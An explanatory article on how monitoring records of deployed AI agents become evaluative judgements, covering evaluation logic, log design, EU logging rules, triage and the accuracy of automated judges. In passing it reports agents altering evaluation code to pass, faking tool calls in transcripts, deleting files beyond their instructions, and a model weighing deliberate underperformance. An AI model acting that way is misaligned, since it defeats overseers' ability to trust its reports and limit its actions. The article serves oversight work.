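# Post-deployment monitoring of AI systems: how recorded evidence becomes evaluative judgement

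## What a monitoring record shows and what a judgement adds

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting information about an AI system once people are using it. Developers test their models before release, but tests cannot reproduce everything that users and other software will do to a system, and the same model may give different responses to the same input. Companies therefore keep logs, run automated checks on them, take complaints and write up incidents. Someone still has to judge from this evidence whether the system behaved acceptably, which is a separate task with its own methods and possible errors.

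Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and use software on its own) access to a shared drive and asks it to free up space. The next morning the log contains 400 delete commands, each marked successful. Nobody can yet say whether that is good or bad. The files may be temporary copies that the agent made, or the accounts department's only set of last year's invoices. The instructions may or may not have covered the folder. A nightly backup may make the loss trivial. Some firms forbid any deletion that a person has not confirmed, while others object only if the data cannot be recovered. The log does not even establish that 400 files are gone, since "successful" may mean only that the storage system accepted the command.

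### The terms

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring record | Anything stored about a system in use: logs, transcripts, automated flags, complaints, incident reports | The log with its 400 delete commands |
| Finding of fact | A supported statement of what happened, with no claim about whether it was acceptable | The agent deleted 400 files, 12 of them outside the folder named in its instructions |
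| Standard | The stated rule, threshold or comparison against which someone judges behaviour | The agent may delete files only in the named folder |
| Evaluative judgement | A conclusion that behaviour was or was not acceptable, reached by comparing findings with a standard | The agent's conduct was unacceptable, because 12 deletions broke the rule |
| Verdict | An evaluative judgement that a named person or body issues, with reasons | The head of IT signs that conclusion and explains it |

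For an agent, the most detailed record is usually the transcript, which is the stored sequence of its inputs, outputs and tool calls, along with its written reasoning if the company keeps it. A flag is a mark that a person or program puts on a record to show that the record may need review. A program that flags the 400 deletions has only matched them to a pattern its designers worried about, though people easily mistake a flag for a judgement. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or acted outside what it was authorised to do, though laws and public databases define the word more narrowly.

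### Scriven's logic of evaluation

The fullest account of how to get from findings to a judgement comes from programme evaluation, the profession that assesses schools, clinics, aid projects and public policies. Its main theorist on this point is the philosopher Michael Scriven. In *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, Scriven defines evaluation as the process of determining merit, worth or significance, or roughly how good a thing is, how valuable it is and how much it matters.

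*The Nature of Evaluation Part I* (Scriven, 1999) explains that such a conclusion usually requires two kinds of premise. Factual premises describe what the thing is, what it did and what effect it had. Value premises provide the principles for judging it, and Scriven lists eight sources for them: law, scientific and mathematical standards of truth, professional or organisational codes of conduct, assessments of need, definitions, market research, logic and ethics. In the deletion case, a company would probably draw on its own code of conduct first, and on the law if the files held personal data.

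Nunns, Peace and Witten (2015), in *Evaluative reasoning in public-sector evaluation in Aotearoa New Zealand*, set out Scriven's general logic as four steps:

1. Establish criteria of merit, the respects in which the thing can be good or bad.
2. Construct standards, the level of performance required on each criterion.
3. Measure performance against the criteria.
4. Combine the results into a judgement of merit or worth.

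Suppose the company chooses three criteria for its agent: it stays within its instructions, the data can be recovered, and it reports what it did. The standards are no deletions outside the named folder, recovery within one working day, and a closing summary that lists every deletion. Staff then measure the results and find that 388 of the 400 deleted files were inside the folder and 12 were outside it. IT restored all 400 from backup in three hours, and the summary listed all 400.

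The difficulty begins at the fourth step, combining the findings. If the company scores each criterion by the share of files that met it, the agent gets 97%, 100% and 100%, an average of 99%, which looks excellent. But Scriven also describes bars, which are absolute minimums on a single criterion. A candidate who falls below a bar is rejected, however well they do on the other criteria. If the company sets a bar on staying within instructions, the agent fails because of the 12 files. The findings are the same in both cases, so the result depends on how the company decides to combine them, and that decision can't be derived from the log.

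Scriven advises checking the barred criteria first, since a failure there makes checking the rest unnecessary, and setting bars with great care because they are so powerful. He is equally cautious about weights. A company that wants to count authorisation for more than recoverability has to say how much more, such as one and a half times or twice as much, and he considers such numbers extremely difficult to validate.

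He also separates ranking from grading, which matters a good deal for software that changes every few months. Ranking puts things in order, while grading puts each one in a category with its own meaning, such as "acceptable". The top-ranked item in a set may still have negligible merit. If a new version of the agent deletes 12 files outside its folder where the old one deleted 60, the new version is better, but it may still not be good enough.

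Deborah Fournier's dissertation *Reasoning in Evaluation* (1993) distinguished a general logic, which the many approaches to evaluation share, from a working logic, the detailed way in which each approach follows it. On that view, people who judge AI systems can borrow the four steps unchanged but need their own criteria, standards and sense of what counts as good evidence. The AI field has yet to agree on these.

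Scriven rejects the old objection that values are matters of taste and that no facts can support a conclusion about them. He replies that science could not operate on those terms, because scientists constantly judge the quality of instruments, data, experimental designs and one another's papers, and nobody regards those judgements as mere preference. A narrower objection is more serious. *The evolving syntheses of program value*, an article in the *American Journal of Evaluation*, disputes Scriven's claim that rules for the final synthesis will reduce bias, arguing that bias enters earlier, through the statements of need, the standards and the weights. The deletion case supports this argument, since whoever decided where to set the bar decided the result. Still, an outsider can more easily dispute a bar that the company wrote down before the event than a reviewer's unstated sense that 12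 files out of 400 is not so bad.

Even professional evaluators follow the logic unevenly. Nunns and her colleagues examined 28 evaluation reports from New Zealand public agencies. Of these, 24 ended in a judgement, but 11 of those 24 based it on value words, such as "successful", that the report never defined. Eleven of the 28, including some of the same reports, gave no clear argument leading from the evidence to the conclusion. These figures are rough because the sample is not representative and the counts are slightly inconsistent (six reports are counted as defining their standards, but eight as having every element, including defined standards).

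Ozeki, Coryn and Schröter (2019), in *Evaluation logic in practice*, surveyed members of the American Evaluation Association and found about 72% unfamiliar with the four-step logic of evaluation. Even so, 82% said they identify criteria and 75% said they combine results into a conclusion. Fewer said they set standards (61%) or compare performance with them (62%). Engineers reading logs probably skip those two steps at least as often as these professional evaluators do.

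### Why evaluators separate monitoring from evaluation

In programme evaluation, monitoring means tracking chosen indicators over time, such as pupils enrolled, vaccines delivered or money spent. In *Evaluative Reasoning*, a guide for evaluators of aid programmes, Davidson (2014) writes that decision-makers find it useful to know how much an outcome has changed, but also need to know how good it is, given the resources it took and the needs it was meant to serve.

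Scriven (1999), in *The Nature of Evaluation Part II*, refers to the early stage of the field as the "primitive identification of evaluation with monitoring". For decades, he says, textbooks recommended that evaluators identify a programme's goals, turn them into measurable objectives and check whether participants had reached them. He thinks this method absurd, because a goal may be set too low or have nothing to do with what people need, and because the method ignores side effects, cost and cheaper ways of doing the same thing. He argues that it survived because programme managers paid for the evaluations and wanted to know whether they had met their goals.

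People can make the same mistake when they monitor an AI agent. For example, an operator asks an agent to free disk space, and the agent deletes invoices to do it. The dashboard shows 50 gigabytes freed, so the task counts as a success. The dashboard doesn't show the lost invoices because nobody thought to make them an indicator.

The two activities also need different evidence. One skill Scriven wants evaluators to learn is distinguishing what it takes to establish causation from what it takes to establish culpability. A transcript may be enough to show that the agent's command removed a file. But to say that the agent, its operator or its developer was at fault, a reviewer has to know what each could have foreseen and what rules applied to them.

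Engineers who manage risk make a similar distinction. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence in international standards. An organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage, later works out how likely and how severe a risk is, and then separately compares the result with the criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) proposes a framework for evaluating AI in the places where people use it, which also starts from what the people affected care about. Its example is a school worried that teachers and pupils will defer to a chatbot. Evaluators first have to turn "over-reliance" into behaviour they can observe. Continuous monitoring comes last, after analysis and advice, partly to check that the controls still work.

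The AI field's vocabulary blurs the distinction between findings and judgements. "Evaluation" commonly means a test of a model, such as a scored set of exam questions, and the score is a finding until someone says what score is good enough. The main United States government survey of the subject, however, defines monitoring as any type of measurement and counts evaluation as one example. The name matters less than whether someone has compared the measurement with a standard.

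### What records exist and who holds them

That survey is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories.

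| Category | What the monitor asks | A difficulty that participants or papers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Few agreed baselines or thresholds; correct answers to compare with come late or never |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Usage data do not reveal what users intended |
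| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it is under observation |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Many organisations do not check for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Every question in the middle column contains a value word or implies a rule, so nobody can answer it without a standard. Workshop participants complained of lacking such standards. One said that it is often unclear what to monitor and how, and another said that nobody knows what the plan is once a monitor detects an anomaly. These are anonymous remarks from the organisers' notes, so they are good evidence of what practitioners find hard but not of how often monitoring fails.

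Each kind of record has its own slant. Logs and transcripts are the most complete, but only for events that somebody chose to store. Automated flags cover large volumes but reflect what their designers had in mind. Complaints reveal harm that no log contains, though participants warned Rao and colleagues that most users ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be the unhappy ones. Incident reports add context but depend heavily on what the press covers.

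No single party has all the information. In the deletion case, the model's developer may have the text that passed through the model, the cloud host may have the record of the storage commands, and the company may have the folder permissions and the backups. Only the clerk whose invoices disappeared knows what they were for. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers, hosts and providers each have partial information, and that a developer does not know how customers use its model unless the firm deploying it monitors that use and reports back.

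Some reasons for not passing this information back are legitimate. Activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent, and a developer may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Participants also mentioned less defensible reasons, including a lack of incentives to report incidents and some organisations' preference for keeping embarrassing information to themselves. Some records never reach the company because employees use personal accounts to ask AI services work questions.

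### Three settings and the order of the work

The records come from three settings, and each case below is labelled with its setting. The first is products in public use, such as chatbots and driverless cars, where strangers bear the consequences and complaints come from outside. The second is agents that companies use internally, where one organisation may own the instructions, files and logs and never have to tell anyone what happened. The third is test runs in which a developer gives an agent a task in an environment that should be sealed, but the agent acts on a live system that belongs to someone else.

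NIST defines "post-deployment" as starting when a system goes into at least partial working operation, which excludes runs of this last kind. They belong here because their effects on the outside owner are as real as those of any product, and that owner never agreed to take part. Their frequency needs to be treated separately because testers often try to provoke bad behaviour, so a rate from such runs does not apply to ordinary use.

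In all three settings the work follows roughly the same order. Someone has to keep records good enough to answer the question later, and then pick out the events that need a judgement from far more material than people can read. Investigators establish what happened and why. A reviewer compares a single incident with a standard, or compares many reports with how much the system was used and with a suitable alternative, such as human drivers or an earlier version. Reporting laws require some companies to send some of this to an authority. A person or body entitled to judge the system then issues a verdict, and someone acts on it by changing, restricting or withdrawing the system. The work can stop at any of these points, sometimes when a company already has the decisive record but has assigned nobody to read it.

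## Keeping records that can answer the question

A company has to decide what its logs will contain before it knows which incident it will have to explain. Suppose the head of IT in the deletion case wants to know whether the agent had permission to delete the 12 files outside its folder. The log lists the commands but not the permissions in force when each one ran, and an administrator tightened those permissions at nine the next morning. Nobody can now find out what the agent had permission to do at 2 a.m. Running the agent again won't answer the question, because it may take a different path each time it gets the same request.

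So a company has to start by listing the findings it will need after an incident. It then works out what information each finding depends on and has its software save that information as events happen. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) describes a way to test these records, called a proof drill, in which a company has to produce the record of a single case on demand: what the system received, what it produced, who reviewed the output, what changed afterwards and which system was in force at the time. If a field is missing, engineers can add it before it is needed for a real incident.

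### Evidentiary adequacy

A log may be complete and unaltered and still not contain the answer. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test for this called evidentiary adequacy. He first defines a record E as answering a yes-or-no question D if some procedure f, applied to E alone, gives the correct answer to D in every case the question covers. No such procedure exists if two situations with different correct answers would leave identical records.

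The test applies to questions about particular events and how they relate to each other. In general form, did an event X, belonging to legal category C, stand in relation R to an event Y? A record can answer such a question only if it contains two things, explicitly or in some equivalent form:

- typing, which places the recorded events in the relevant legal category, such as "personal data" or "external recipient"
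- the relation on which the truth depends, for example that one message derived from another, or that an authorisation was still valid when the agent used it.

Janssen works through four such questions. For each he imagines a bare log, which records that an action occurred, when it occurred and whether the system permitted it.

| Question | What the bare log shows | What else the record needs |
|---|---|---|
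| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | Something went out | The category of the data, and whether the channel crosses an external boundary |
| Was a human able to intervene? | The action ran | Who had authority to stop it at that point, and how long they had to do so |
| Did the information barrier hold? | One agent read and another sent | Which side of the barrier each was dealing with, and whether the message derived from what the first agent read |
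| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | The agent used it | Who granted it, what it covered, whether anyone had revoked it, and whether it was valid at that moment |

The second question is easy to get wrong. If the agent deleted all 400 files in 20 seconds, a supervisor who received the alert after a minute had a stop button but could not have used it in time. The list of commands would be the same even if she had been watching the whole time.

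Information barriers at banks illustrate the third question. They keep confidential facts about a deal away from colleagues who trade shares. Suppose a bank has two agents. Agent A can read confidential documents in a "deal room", and Agent B can send messages to the trading desk. A reads a document and B sends a message. The access rules permit both actions, so the log marks both as permitted. But the barrier was still breached if information from A's document ended up in B's message.

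Suppose B either wrote its message from that morning's newspapers or drew on a summary of the document that A had saved in a shared folder. A log of only the reading and the sending would contain the same two lines in either case. If B sent the message seven minutes after A opened the document, a reviewer may become suspicious, but the timing doesn't prove anything. An access policy can't catch the breach either, because it checks one agent, one resource and one action at a time. To answer the question, the record has to link the document to the message and label the deal room and the trading desk as opposite sides of the barrier.

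How demanding this is depends on what "hold" means. Under a strict definition, which computer scientists call noninterference, nothing in the deal room may affect what the desk receives. This is a claim about how different possible runs compare, so one generally cannot establish it from a single run's log. A more practical definition relies on taint tracking, in which software labels data at its source and follows the label as the data moves. A single log is then enough if it keeps the labels and links.

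However, taint tracking has large gaps. It can't follow information when a summary drops the link to its source, when a tool's inner workings are hidden, when the information passes through the model's internal state, or when a person reads it on one screen and types it into another. Language models constantly summarise and rephrase, so these gaps may include many of the cases a bank would worry about most.

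Janssen claims only that his criterion is necessary. A record that meets it may still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or produced in bad faith, and the people who read it may be incompetent or may read it too late. He also leaves out fairness, robustness, non-discrimination, explainability and transparency, because these are properties of behaviour across many cases or matters of evaluation. For example, a well-labelled log of one loan refusal can't show whether a lender's system discriminates.

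The criterion is nearly true by definition, since a record can't answer a question if it lacks a fact the answer depends on. He concedes that it would be trivial if companies' logs already had the typing and relations. By his reading, neither the US government's AI risk-management framework nor ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, specifies a record that has both, though he rates that claim as contestable. Requiring both also seems slightly too strict. He lists only labels as the information missing for the question about protected data, and his planned experiment includes a question that depends on typing but not on a relation. It seems safer to say that a record needs whichever of the two the question depends on.

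The planned experiment would give the same cases to three panels of practitioners in fields such as data protection and audit. One panel would see only an action log, the second would also see how the data flowed, and the third would see both plus the legal labels. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". If the panel with only the action log did as well on relational questions as the panel with all the information, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July 2026 version reports no results, and recruitment had not begun. The author's consultancy, Apparens, sells AI governance services, and he discloses a professional interest in the adoption of such specifications. For now, the criterion is most useful as a checklist for people who design logs.

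### What outcome scores leave out

Many systems record the result well but keep a poor record of how the agent reached it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this omission in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They read hundreds of logs from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and compared what they found with reports from organisations that test AI models. Their evidence comes from tests, so the frequencies they found do not carry over to products in use. But a benchmark that stores only "pass" or "fail" has much the same defect as the dashboard that counted the freed disk space but not the lost invoices.

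Some agents passed by finding the answers in online write-ups, or by reading a bug's later fix in the code's version history. Others altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. In the opposite direction, a scoring bug on one benchmark understated the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Customer-service agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. In one safety test, OpenAI's o3 model considered in its written reasoning whether to underperform on purpose, then answered honestly. Its final answer would look the same as that of a model that never considered underperforming. Likewise, a coding agent gets the same "fail" for a small syntax error as for deleting an entire branch of the code.

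For a closer look the researchers took τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles simulated airline customers under a written policy. They ran 13 models on its 50 tasks and measured how often an agent would succeed on all of five attempts at a task. The average was 20.8%. After reading the logs, they concluded that 25 of the tasks were themselves faulty:

- in nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy
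- in eight, the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions
- in eight, the database or the grading contained errors.

Without the faulty tasks, the average rose to 40.0%, which implies that the agents passed only about 1.6% of them on average. A team at Amazon separately reviewed the 50 tasks and agreed with the researchers about 41, so the finding doesn't rest on one group's opinion, although nine disagreements is quite a lot.

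The logs also showed a weakness that was not visible in the overall scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, which would surely matter to an airline choosing between them.

A transcript of the agent's actions is often not enough for this kind of reading. Kirgis and colleagues divide a full log into inputs (everything the agent had before it started), execution (its reasoning, tool calls and the results that came back) and outputs (its final submission and the grade it received). To tell whether an agent took a forbidden shortcut, a reviewer needs the full instructions and constraints as well as the actions. Those instructions may be spread across the benchmark, the model provider and the software that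 connects the model to its tools. Kirgis and colleagues report that this kind of missing context is the most common obstacle.

Automated judges, which are language models used to read and classify records, are not reliable even with full context. The researchers gave two of them the transcripts, the policy and the answer key. Human reviewers considered 25 tasks faulty. GPT-5 flagged 23 of these and raised 12 false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 and raised nine.

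### Choosing what to keep

More detailed records help investigators more, but they cost money and expose more private information. Janssen predicts that extra volume will add less and less if the new entries aren't labelled by type or linked to other entries. An operator might therefore do better to record who authorised each deletion than to store every intermediate message twice. Records should also include the agent's written reasoning because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, signs of what an agent intends often appear there before it acts.

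*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a detailed format for stored records. Kainan and Hershman both work at JFrog, a company that sells software for storing and distributing code. Their format keeps one log for each session, meaning one run or conversation of an agent. When the work is finished, separate software signs a statement that links the sessions to their outcome, such as a code change or a resolved support ticket. An investigator could then start from a faulty piece of code and find every session that contributed to it.

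Each session log must have an identifier, the name and version of the software that ran the agent, and at least one event with a time. The signed statement must identify the outcome, the result and an accountable owner. Naming the human reviewers and the model is optional in the general format, even though the designers want investigators to be able to ask which model was involved. The format also has no standard field for the legal category of the data that an agent read. By Janssen's test, a company could not use the format to settle the information-barrier question unless it added that field and tracked the flow of data between the agents.

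Kainan and Hershman describe the components but do not report using them in practice, and their sample records are illustrative. They mention two other formats, both still drafts. TRACE v0.2 links an execution to a model, a policy and a fingerprint of the tool transcript, but not to the resulting code change. Agent Trace records who or what wrote each line of code.

#### Protection against tampering

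Their format protects logs with digests and signatures. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, so editing the file changes the code. A valid signature shows that an authorised signer issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact. Digests and signatures can't stop someone from deleting a log, and they can't be used to reconstruct it.

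The agent may also interfere with the record. Investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Kainan and Hershman would therefore keep the log store and the signing key where the agent's tools cannot access them. A session that bypasses the logging software leaves no entry, so they would have the system block any release whose evidence is missing.

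#### Privacy and retention

Transcripts contain whatever people typed or the agent opened, including medical details, passwords and other people's names. Kirgis and colleagues suggest anonymising them and giving independent evaluators controlled access. If a company blanks out a customer's bank details, a later reader can't tell whether protected data left the company. Replacing them with the label "bank details" hides the numbers but still shows what kind of data it was.

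Deleting logs early reduces the harm from a leak, but people often discover damage late. The accounts clerk may not notice that last year's invoices are missing until the tax return is due, ten months after the agent deleted them. If the company keeps logs for only six months, it will have no way to find out why they are gone.

Some business customers sign zero-retention contracts, under which the model's developer does not store prompts or responses after the model has answered. This protects confidential material but leaves the customer responsible for keeping transcripts. If the customer assumes the developer has a copy, there may be no transcript to examine after an incident.

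### Logging and retention duties in the EU

The EU AI Act will require some operators to keep logs. Its *Article 12* covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes some AI used in areas such as recruitment and policing, and certain safety components of regulated products. These systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation using the system.

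Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

Article 19, as Kainan and Hershman summarise it, requires the provider to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same minimum for deployers, who must also monitor the system's operation. Both retention duties cover only logs under that party's control, and do not apply where other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. A provider that never receives a customer's logs, for instance because of a zero-retention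 contract, would seem to have nothing to keep under Article 19.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing late technical standards as one reason. For some of those products, the Commission may limit the logging and provider-retention duties where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

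The three articles set no file format and no test for an "appropriate" retention period beyond the six-month minimum. They do not mention written reasoning or protection against tampering. They also don't require a company to keep logs for longer after an incident, although GovAI, a research organisation, has made a proposal on data preservation.

Lawyers and engineers may also disagree about how much Article 12 requires. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. Janssen makes the weaker claim that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 without showing that the effective human oversight required by Article 14 was possible. His reading seems closer to the text, since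 Article 12 states the purposes of logging but mentions the people involved only for biometric systems.

Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. ISO/IEC (2025) drafted an international standard on AI system logging, with common requirements and a model of the information to record. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a European draft on the same subject, went out for comment in May 2026. Neither was final in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

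Many agents will fall outside these rules. Kainan and Hershman note that the duties apply to a high-risk system in operation and do not automatically apply to a development tool that helped to make another product. An office agent that clears disk space probably isn't high-risk, so the company would be free under these articles to delete the log of the missing invoices at any time.

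## Picking out the events that need a judgement

Even a company that keeps every transcript can read very few of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, analysed 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests and noted that many of its transcripts are dozens of pages long. If each took an hour to read, one person would need more than three years of full-time work, and a widely used product can produce that many sessions in an hour. Companies therefore narrow the material in stages until there is little enough for people to review.

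### From all traffic to a review queue

The stage that takes the least computing is a fixed rule, such as flagging any session in which an agent deletes more than 100 files. A company can run it on everything. It would catch an agent that deleted 400 files but miss one that deleted only 12 invoices. Classifiers, which are small models trained on labelled examples, are more flexible. They may recognise a distressed user whose messages contain none of the words on a keyword list. But they do worse on behaviour that was missing from their training examples, and they are often given a single message or command when the problem lies in the sequence.

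An automated judge can read the whole transcript against written instructions. It could compare each delete command with the folder named in the task and find the 12 files outside it. Running a judge costs far more per session, so companies may use one only on a fraction of the traffic or on records that a cheaper stage has flagged.

A judge that reads only the log also can't see what happened outside it. You, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* that an agent's effects on files, databases and web pages may not appear in the text. In the deletion case, such a judge would have to take the word "successful" on trust. The survey covers newer judges that can open files, run code or look up documents before they decide. These did better than ordinary judges on some tests and not on others. The tests mostly concerned which of two answers people prefer, so we learn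 little from them about how well a judge finds missing evidence.

User reports can reveal harm that none of this software was set up to detect. The accounts clerk can notice that her invoices are gone without knowing how agents fail. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a similar case from Anthropic's internal use. An agent that no monitoring covered deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were missing. But people report only what they notice and connect with the AI system, and they may do so months later.

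Random sampling doesn't depend on what reviewers already suspect, so it can turn up kinds of failure nobody has thought of, but it is poor at finding rare events.

Finally, a person triages the flagged records, sorting them by urgency and deciding which get a full review. The best first questions are usually whether the harm is still going on and whether anyone can still undo it. If the company overwrites its backups after 30 days, someone needs to review the flag on the missing invoices before then. The reviewer also needs the authority to act, or access to someone who has it. In the Raine lawsuit against OpenAI, discussed later, a family alleges that flags led to no intervention.

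### Why most flags are false

Serious violations are rare in ordinary use, which greatly affects how likely a flag is to be correct. As an illustration, suppose a product has 10 million sessions in a month, of which 100 contain a serious violation. Its monitor catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions.

| | Real violations | Other sessions | Share of flags that are real |
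|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| After the monitor | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After a second review | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of other sessions. If 100 of 10 million sessions are violations, it will correctly flag about 95 sessions and wrongly flag about 10,000, so more than 99% of its flags will be false. On a test set in which half the sessions were violations, 99.9% of its flags would be right, even though its error rates would be the same.

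The last row of the table adds a second review that keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. At ten minutes per record, this cuts human review time from about 1,700 hours to 31, but it raises the number of missed violations from five to 14 out of 100. The 90% and 1% have to come from tests on records that the first stage flagged. Those records are harder than average because they include the ones the first monitor wrongly flagged, and a second judge built on the same model may well make the same mistakes.

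### Sampling the records that nobody flagged

In this example, the company's monitor is assumed to miss 5% of violations. In practice that figure would come from tests, and a monitor may do worse on real traffic. Suppose agents have started to send documents to the wrong customer and no rule or judge checks for that. The review queue will look normal, and the company can only find the problem by reading some sessions that nobody flagged.

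If the sample is random, even a clean result gives a measurable amount of reassurance. Let *p* be the true share of sessions with a violation and *n* the number of sessions that reviewers read. The chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

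If reviewers read 3,000 random sessions and find no violation, the rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence. In 10 million sessions, that would be 10,000 violations. To lower this upper bound to 100 violations, reviewers would have to read 300,000 random sessions and find none.

A sample of 3,000 is therefore almost useless for counting the rare violations in the example, because it has about a 3% chance of containing even one of the 100. It is much more useful for finding a common problem that the monitor misses. If 20,000 sessions involved a document sent to the wrong customer, reviewers would expect to see about six of them in the sample, with roughly a one in 400 chance of seeing none.

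The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only half, the ceiling doubles to 20,000. The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent, which is false if one customer's faulty agent produces thousands of them. A company can make better use of the same reviewing effort by sampling more heavily where an agent can delete data or spend money, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates an overall rate.

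### How accurate automated judges are

Researchers usually test an automated judge by comparing its verdicts with those of people who read the same records. Percentage agreement can mislead badly when the events are rare. In the example above, a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of sessions.

Many studies therefore report Cohen's kappa (κ), which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

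κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows how much correcting for chance can matter. A language model read 1,917 agent records and decided whether the evidence in each supported every factual claim in the agent's answer. The study compared its verdicts with those of a formal check, a fixed procedure applied to the same records. The two agreed 77.6% of the time. But the model approved only 6.4% of answers and the formal check 20.9%, so they would agree on about 75.4% by chance, nearly always because both rejected the answer. Kappa is therefore (77.6 − 75.4) / (100 − 75.4), or 0.09. The comparison involved no human experts, so it can't show which of the two was right.

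Studies that did use human reviewers have found that their agreement with the judge ranged from weak to near-perfect, and much of the variation seems to depend on the question the judge was asked. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge checked whether phone-operating agents had met each item on a written list. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge grading notes for each subgoal of a task. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared a judge's safety verdicts with those of doctoral students who specialised in safety.

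Other studies assessed the quality of the agent's work along the way. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) had judges grade agents' goals, plans and actions. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested judges on agents that try to explain how a model works internally, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested judges on agents that plan experiments.

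| Study | What the judge assessed | Records | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Items on a checklist, and overall success | 100 | κ 0.89 per item, 0.94 per task |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | Subgoals, with grading notes | Several datasets | κ 0.84 to 0.92 |
| *Your Agent May Misevolve* | Safety when agents made and reused tools | 25 for each of two models | κ 0.72 and 0.82 |
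| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* | Several aspects of plans and actions | Development part of a set of 117 | κ 0.64 to 0.86 |
| *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* | Final explanations, and soundness of the plan to validate them | A human-annotated subset | κ 0.75 and 0.86 for final output, 0.48 for the plan |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Quality of experimental reasoning | 60 | Correlations of 0.41 and 0.54 |

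Judges did best when someone had already broken the question into specific items. They did worse at assessing whether a plan or an experiment was sound, but people also find that hard. The human reviewers in the circuit study agreed less with one another about plans than about final outputs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the experts' correlation with each other was 0.73. With only 60 records, the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gap between experts and judges may be partly due to chance.

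Some of the higher figures also make the judges look better than the evidence supports. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* counted ambiguous cases as agreement. *iPrefBench* gave each record to only one of its two annotators, so nobody can tell whether two people would have agreed with each other as often as a person agreed with the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) describes a stricter design in which three experts independently labelled the same 100 records, using exactly the information the judge had but without seeing its verdicts.

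#### A jury that had the answer key

The most discouraging result comes from *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and many safety plans rely on monitors that read it. The researchers asked three models to analyse pieces of code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then voted on the parts of each analysis, and the majority votes determined whether the analysis was labelled correct, partially correct or incorrect.

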